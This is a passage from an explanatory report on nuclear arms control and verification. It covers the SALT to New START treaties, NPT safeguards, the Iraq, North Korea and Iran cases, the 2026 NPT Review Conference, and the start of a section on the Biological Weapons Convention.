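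SALT II, signed in 1979, limited missiles with multiple warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Senate did not approve the treaty, but both countries mostly kept to its limits until the United States deliberately exceeded one in 1986.

### Inspectors at missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

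Many of these missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. A complete ban made checking easier, because any such missile outside the agreed destruction process was a violation, just as any mine outside the international authority would have been under the 1946 plan. Each country's inspectors also watched the other's crews burn, crush and blow up the missiles, and up to 30 inspectors could live outside one factory in each country to check what left the gate. These inspection rights expired in 2001.

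The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) was the first to cut long-range forces substantially. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so each side could calculate the other's total by counting launchers, without looking inside the missiles. Both countries also shared most of the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts the number of short-notice inspections at 28 a year.

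New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped total launchers and bombers at 800, including empty launchers. This cap guarded against breakout, in which a country quickly exceeds the treaty's limits by loading hundreds of spare launchers.

New START inspectors counted warheads directly. They arrived at a base on short notice and picked one missile, which the hosts opened with the warheads covered. The inspectors could see how many warheads there were but not how they were built. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal is possible when inspections show whether a state has complied and little else, and New START's inspections came close to this.

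Each country could make ten such visits a year, and eight more to sites that held only undeployed equipment. The two sides also kept a shared database, gave every missile and bomber its own identifying mark, and notified each other of movements. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its Votkinsk plant. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications over the treaty's first nine years.

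| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchange, test data, inspections | Expired in 2009 |
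| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchange, inspections | Expired in 2026 |

### How much of the fall in warheads the treaties caused

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. It notes that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent treaties.

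The American nuclear stockpile fell by almost half before START I took effect in December 1994, from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 in 1994, according to figures the US government declassified in 2010. Many of the warheads removed in those years were for short-range weapons, which no treaty limited. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons from ground forces and surface ships, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Neither man asked for inspections. None of the treaties required a country to destroy warheads, and even under the INF Treaty, crews could remove the warhead before they destroyed the missile.

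The treaties are a more plausible cause of the cuts in long-range forces. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START I in July 1991, so military planners were already working towards its limits. The treaty also required destroying silos, submarine tubes and bombers, which take much longer to replace than it takes to bring a warhead back from storage.

New START required much less of Russia than of the United States. In the first data exchange, in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and 882 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia declared 1,537 and 521, so it was already below both limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a strong critic of New START, quotes the Russian arms expert Aleksey Arbatov as saying that the treaty essentially limited American forces. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about this pattern, in which a state complies easily because it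 has promised little.

But the ceiling also limited future growth, and Russia stayed at or near it even while at war in Ukraine and on very bad terms with Washington. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the fall in warheads, but the treaties do more to explain why the number of deployed long-range weapons did not rise again when relations worsened.

That restraint did not extend to the world's arsenals as a whole. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of warheads available for military use has risen from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling their retired warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) expect that states may soon add more warheads each year than they dismantle.

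### Withdrawal, suspension and expiry

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Moscow had once said that such a step would justify leaving START I, but Russia stayed in and signed a further treaty on deployed warheads that year. It did abandon START II, a 1993 agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The withdrawal had more serious consequences than this mild immediate reaction suggested, because Russia also began work on new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, that President Putin has described as a way round American defences.

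The INF Treaty ended after a dispute over a breach. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty. Inspection rights under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the American evidence came from intelligence that the United States was reluctant to publish. The United States withdrew in August 2019. It also complained that the treaty left China, which was not a party, free to build such missiles.

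This was what Iklé called a restorative response, since the United States regained the right to build what Russia had allegedly already built. Both countries now use that right. Russia has fired its new intermediate-range Oreshnik missile, armed with conventional warheads, at Ukraine. The United States has sent the Philippines a launcher that the treaty would have banned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

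New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine and the nuclear weapons of Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data.

Satellites and other intelligence still gave Washington a fairly good picture of Russia's arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes American findings that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024 but did not exceed it on a large scale. Without inspectors, the United States could probably have detected a major build-up but could not tell whether Russia was slightly over the limit.

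In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchange. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

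No treaty limiting long-range offensive weapons was in force between 1977, when SALT I expired, and 1994. The Federation of American Scientists is therefore not quite right to describe the present as the first time since 1972 without a treaty-bound cap on strategic nuclear weapons. For much of the earlier gap, the two governments observed limits that had expired or had never taken effect, so an informal freeze like the one Putin offered had a precedent. It would have been harder to check this time, because the older limits applied mainly to launchers, which are much easier to count from space than warheads.

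Each country could add warheads fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and put 400 to 500 more warheads on submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both loaded everything they could, their deployed forces might nearly double, although this is unlikely.

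### China and the three-power problem

Washington wants a different treaty mainly because of China. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February that a new agreement must cover all Russian nuclear weapons and the growth of China's stockpile. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, replied the same day that China would not take part at this stage and that the two largest nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

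| Estimates for January 2026 | Deployed long-range warheads | All usable warheads | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,670 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

(The American and Russian deployed figures exceed 1,550 because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, whereas these estimates include the weapons stored at bomber bases.)

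China's position follows from these numbers. A common ceiling at the American level would let China increase its usable warheads sixfold, which the United States would not accept. A ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up 83 per cent of its usable warheads and Russia 86 per cent. A ceiling that preserved the present ratio would make China permanently inferior, and Japan's experience with naval ratios in the 1930s suggests that such an arrangement can come to be resented at home.

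New START's counting rules would not suit China either. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so a limit on deployed warheads would barely affect it. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more intercontinental missile launchers than either Russia or the United States, so a limit on launchers would affect it immediately.

A third power also makes equality harder to define. If the United States wants at least as many weapons as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States, no treaty can satisfy both while China has any weapons. Russia would need at least as many weapons as Russia and China combined.

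The way out is for the United States to stop trying to match the combined total. A country that only needs to be able to retaliate after an attack can accept A < B + C if enough of its weapons would survive. But American plans have also called for destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can be used, which requires more American weapons as China builds more silos. In August 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly preparing to give this aim less weight. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that the change could help avoid a race in long-range weapons, though the same review would give short-range nuclear weapons a larger role.

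### Talks since the treaty expired

Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament on 11 February 2026 that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. The news site Axios had reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but a senior American official said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had used in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The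 next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant (Коммерсантъ).

In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient". He points out that the five permanent members of the Security Council have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would require less of China than deep cuts would, but it would still stop a build-up that China regards as catching up.

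### Who decides to fire

From SALT I to New START, negotiators limited things that a satellite could photograph or an inspector could count. None of these treaties had a rule on who or what could decide to fire the weapons. A government could have connected every silo to software that launched without a human order and still met all three of New START's numerical limits. The inspectors who counted covered warheads had no right to examine the launch system and would not have seen the change.

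## Nuclear inspections and the Security Council: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited two arsenals. Most other countries have agreed to own no nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors verify this. They did so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

### The bargain

The NPT counts any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, a category that covers the Security Council's five permanent members. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty,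 But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

Inspectors can check whether Japan has diverted plutonium, but nobody is responsible for checking whether Russia is negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The article also sets no deadline. A party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

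### From declaration to referral

Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state lists its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and the state reports what comes in and goes out. At least once a year or so the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors check the result by counting, weighing and taking samples. They look for a gap:

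material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a store starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 88.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is missing on paper. Nobody need have stolen it, since scales have errors and some material sticks in pipes. The agency asks whether measurement error could explain the gap, and how the gap compares with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state needs for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of this isotope. Enrichment raises the share to about 4 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons.)

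Accounting alone works badly at very large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without any discrepancy appearing in its records. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras in storage halls. They aim to check material close to weapons grade every month and natural uranium about once a year. This schedule is meant to keep k, the delay before others notice cheating, shorter than the time a state would need to turn the material into a bomb.

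For its first two decades, the nuclear inspection system dealt almost entirely with sites that states had declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997 after the discoveries in Iraq, extended inspections to activities that states might be hiding. A state that adopts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and swab surfaces for particles that reveal past enrichment. More than 140 states have adopted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

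If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's director general reports this to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can declare the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The agency can cut off technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot impose trade sanctions.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded. Four countries had the bomb then. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and there are nine today. South Africa built six weapons in secret, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

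Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons impressive by historical standards. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea is the only country that joined and then built a bomb. But the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. He was warning about what might happen, partly to win support for a test ban, and several of the countries people worried about then had no firm plan to build a weapon.

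States that do not want nuclear weapons are the most likely to promise not to build them, so a low rate of proliferation among NPT members could reflect who joined rather than the treaty's effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this problem about treaties in general. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how favourably each state already viewed such commitments. They still found that states that had ratified the NPT were substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Estimates of what governments privately wanted are bound to be rough, so the result makes a real effect probable but does not establish how large it is.

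American pressure also explains part of the difference. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to abandon work that could have led to a bomb. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has stopped dependent countries from starting programmes. Sanctions look ineffective because governments impose them mainly on the few countries determined enough to go ahead. American pressure and the treaty probably worked together, since safeguards gave the United States evidence to act on and the treaty gave it a rule to cite.

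### Iraq: a hidden programme and a false alarm

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In June 1981 Israel destroyed a reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. Iraq then began to enrich uranium in secret. Throughout the 1980s inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. The inspectors' accounts balanced because the secret work used material Iraq had never declared.

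Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only because Iraq lost a war fought over its invasion of Kuwait. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi troops out in 1991, the Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee this with the IAEA. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors later uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people. Estimates of how far Iraq was from building a bomb range from about a year to several years.

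Iraq had to accept more intrusive inspections than any other state has outside an occupation. It could not sell oil freely until it complied, and at first none of the Security Council's permanent members wanted to protect it. By 1998 the inspectors had destroyed about 38,000 chemical munitions and all the nuclear weapons facilities they knew of. Iraq obstructed them throughout, and they left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for its lack of cooperation.

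The false alarm arose because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records, so inspectors could not confirm what had happened to them. American and British officials treated the unaccounted-for weapons as hidden. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new Council resolution. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Council that they had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fake.

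The United States and Britain invaded thirteen days later. They had failed to get the Council's approval but argued that its earlier resolutions already authorised the use of force. France, Russia and China rejected this argument. An American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Inspections backed by sanctions had therefore worked. The institution had the more accurate information in 2003, but it could not use that information to restrain two permanent members of the Council.

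### North Korea: detection without prevention

The reverse happened in North Korea, where inspectors caught the breach early but could not stop the government from building a bomb. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but let no inspectors in until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's laboratories found from samples that it had separated plutonium several times and so had more than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

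The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining, but imposed no penalties. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but the artillery that North Korea could fire at Seoul helped deter it. In 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium work, with inspectors monitoring the freeze, in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held until late 2002, when it collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of a separate effort to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

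The Council imposed sanctions only after the first test and tightened them after later ones. By the end of 2017 it had banned most North Korean exports and capped oil imports, with Russia and China voting in favor, but North Korea had already tested six devices. In the repeated game, W, the cheater's payoff after discovery, had risen well above the payoff from restraint. The penalty might have deterred North Korea before its first test, but it could not undo the tests already conducted. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

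A UN panel of experts had reported on evasion of these sanctions since 2009. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, while China abstained. Russia was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, a trade that the sanctions forbade and the panel had been investigating. Russia presumably wanted to end reporting that had the standing of a UN panel. The sanctions remain formally in force, and eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have set up their own monitoring team, but its reports lack that standing.

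### Iran: the 2015 deal and the reversed veto

Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when it did not, passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China supported the resolutions at the time.

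In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. It also cut the number of centrifuges it used for enrichment to about 5,000 and applied the Additional Protocol. American officials calculated that Iran would now need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The Council suspended its sanctions in return.

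The negotiators of the Iran deal found a way round the veto, which diplomats called "snapback". If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Permanent members can normally use the veto to shield an ally from sanctions, but here a veto would have brought the sanctions back.

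The nuclear deal with Iran contained no penalty for the other parties if they broke it. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

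On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance (The Express Tribune, 2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says the finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate with an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, but it had been preparing for months, so the vote at most influenced the timing. The United States joined the strikes, which destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, partly because the agency had not condemned the attacks.

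France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback that August, shortly before the option expired. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and pointed out that Iran had signed a new agreement with the IAEA on 9 September covering all its facilities, including the bombed ones. Four members voted for the proposal, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. The French delegate said that Iran had failed to meet even the "minimal demand" of disclosing where its enriched uranium was.

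The reversed veto worked as intended, but two permanent members, Russia and China, refused to recognise the result. Russia declared that no snapback had happened or would happen. Both countries hold that the Council's role in the Iranian nuclear issue ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the nuclear deal was due to expire.

### War and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site, under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that the truce broke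 down two weeks after its announcement. The two governments were exchanging strikes again in September and quietly negotiating in early November, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026).

Inspectors have meanwhile lost track of the most important material. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, similarly estimates that it could yield up to ten bombs. Under the guideline, inspectors should check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes four Western governments telling the board on 19 November that the agency had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half.

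A small hidden plant would be enough to enrich uranium from 60 per cent to the 90 per cent used in weapons, because nearly all the work of enrichment comes earlier. If Iran starts from natural uranium, stops at 60 per cent, and then goes on to 90 per cent, leaving waste at 20 per cent in the last stage, each kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 220 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Only about two of those units come after the 60 per cent mark. One bomb's worth would then need about 62 more units, which a single group of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could supply in about four weeks. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, which would take longer.

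That makes the undeclared location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan particularly worrying. Iran told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, but they have never seen it. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

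Iran has 22 declared nuclear sites. According to FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute that favours a hard line on Iran, the country let inspectors into several undamaged sites until late 2025 but has since stopped those visits. In the quarter before the November board meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. FDD says Iran allowed this exception because Russia insisted.

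Iran's stated reasons for withholding access are partly self-serving, but they have some substance. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections applies here in an extreme form, because if a declaration that satisfied the IAEA leaked, the United States and Israel could use it to choose targets. The Western governments answer that no technical obstacle prevents access and that Iran's legal duty does not depend on its security. Iran's concern and the Western answer can both be valid, and together they explain why demands for access have achieved nothing.

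The missing stockpile does not prove that Iran is building a bomb, since some of it may lie under rubble. The Iraqi case shows the danger of treating a gap in the records as evidence of a hidden weapon. In Iran, however, inspectors had measured the material themselves shortly before they lost track of it.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and eight days later they vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions. Eleven members had voted for the proposal, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had never operated, because the Council had never approved its members. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working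 days of any veto, though it cannot overturn one. At the resulting debate, the Chinese delegate blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty, and adopt their conclusions by consensus. They last agreed on a full set of conclusions in 2010. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied.

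The NPT review conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed mainly over one sentence, which stated that Iran could never pursue or obtain a nuclear weapon. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran, according to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The sentence asked nothing of Iran beyond what the treaty already requires, but Iran would not accept being the only country named in a text that omitted the bombing. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no prospect of agreement and never put the draft to a decision.

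Even a consensus document would have been weak. The five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove commitments that applied to them. As a result, the text called for "constructive dialogue" where earlier drafts had mentioned the urgency of disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other deletions, including criticism of growing arsenals and references to a successor to New START and to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was also cut, apparently because Russia objected. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

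The practical damage is limited. Every duty in the treaty still applies, safeguards continue in almost all countries, and review conferences have failed before without any state leaving. The more serious danger is that states without nuclear weapons could gradually stop honouring their commitments. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear powers that it was "simply wrong" to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain whether or not the five kept theirs. The next review conference is not due until 2031.

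### Whom the system binds

The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce Article VI in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Six of them had not accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the cases against them did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the other three cases, against Britain, India and Pakistan, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. No inspector, court or Council resolution has ever made one of the five permanent members give up a nuclear weapon under the NPT.

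States with a powerful backer have also faced few penalties. In 1981 the Council called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and Israel, with American support, never has. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and the Council condemned them without imposing sanctions. Ten years later the United States persuaded the main suppliers of nuclear technology to exempt India from their ban on trade with countries that refuse full safeguards. The Council enforced disarmament most completely in Iraq, which had no such backer in 1991.

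But how far permanent members protect a client state depends on their own interests. Russia and China voted for sanctions on both Iran and North Korea when they also wanted to stop the two countries' nuclear programmes, and only later began to block even the monitoring of sanctions. Russia's need for weapons for its war in Ukraine changed its policy on North Korea more than anything North Korea did. The Security Council can therefore still act against a client state despite the veto, but whether it does depends on relations among the great powers, however serious the breach is.

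A friendly veto also cannot stop an air force. The main attacks on suspected weapons programmes since 1981 came from individual states or coalitions, and the Council authorised only one of the campaigns, for a different purpose:

| Year | Target | Attackers | Security Council's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Reactor in Iraq | Israel | Condemned the attack, imposed no penalty |
| 1991 | Iraq | US-led coalition | Authorised force to free Kuwait |
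| 1998 | Iraq | United States, Britain | Gave no new authority |
| 2003 | Iraq | United States, Britain and others | Members disputed whether earlier resolutions allowed it |
| 2007 | Reactor in Syria | Israel | Took no action |
| 2025 | Iran | Israel, United States | Gave no authority |
| 2026 | Iran | United States, Israel | Gave no authority |

Supporters of such attacks argue that they achieve what the Council will not. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, and Iran has lost its known enrichment plants. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on interviews with Iraqi scientists and on their documents, found that the 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor turned a slow and half-hearted effort into a secret and much larger one. The strikes on Iran destroyed centrifuges that inspectors could monitor, and inspectors cannot find the uranium that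 remains. Whether the strikes have delayed an Iranian bomb depends on how much of that uranium Iran can recover and whether it has somewhere to enrich it.

The attacks may also lead other governments to conclude that giving up or delaying a bomb is dangerous. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that disarming had left Libya open to invasion. Iraq and Iran had no bomb when the United States attacked them, while North Korea has one and has not been attacked. North Korea's artillery had already discouraged an attack in 1994, so the bomb is not the whole explanation. A government that feels threatened may still decide that it needs a bomb, and the IAEA could not protect it if it chose to disarm.

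## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme

Few civilians own weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors can keep track of it. Disease-causing organisms are harder to police, because hospitals, vaccine makers and farm laboratories handle them every day. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 nevertheless restricted the great powers more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because it banned the weapons for every member. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), counts 189 parties and describes the convention as the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

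### A ban that depends on purpose

Members promise never to make, store or acquire biological agents or toxins (poisons that living things make) in types or amounts that a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from an attack, cannot justify. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but keeping the same microbe to make a weapon is illegal. Members also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver the banned agents.

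A ban on particular organisms or equipment would have crippled medicine and much of industry. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts even considered restricting breweries, whose equipment can also produce weapons. A fixed list would also have gone out of date. The convention covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies without amendment to viruses that researchers design with AI. In August 2026 American researchers reported using AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as E. coli, work that the convention permits.

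The drawback is that an inspector has to judge the owner's intent, which the American consultants of 1946 had thought hopeless for atomic energy. Quantities can sometimes help, as when UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. In 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme. But those inspectors had unusually wide access to a defeated country, and judging purpose from a distance is much less reliable. Lewis cites the 1998 American attack on a medicine factory in Sudan, which relied on satellite images and a soil sample. He writes that the United States suspected biological weapons, but American officials alleged chemical ones. No convincing proof of weapons work at the factory has emerged.

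### Why the convention has no inspectorate

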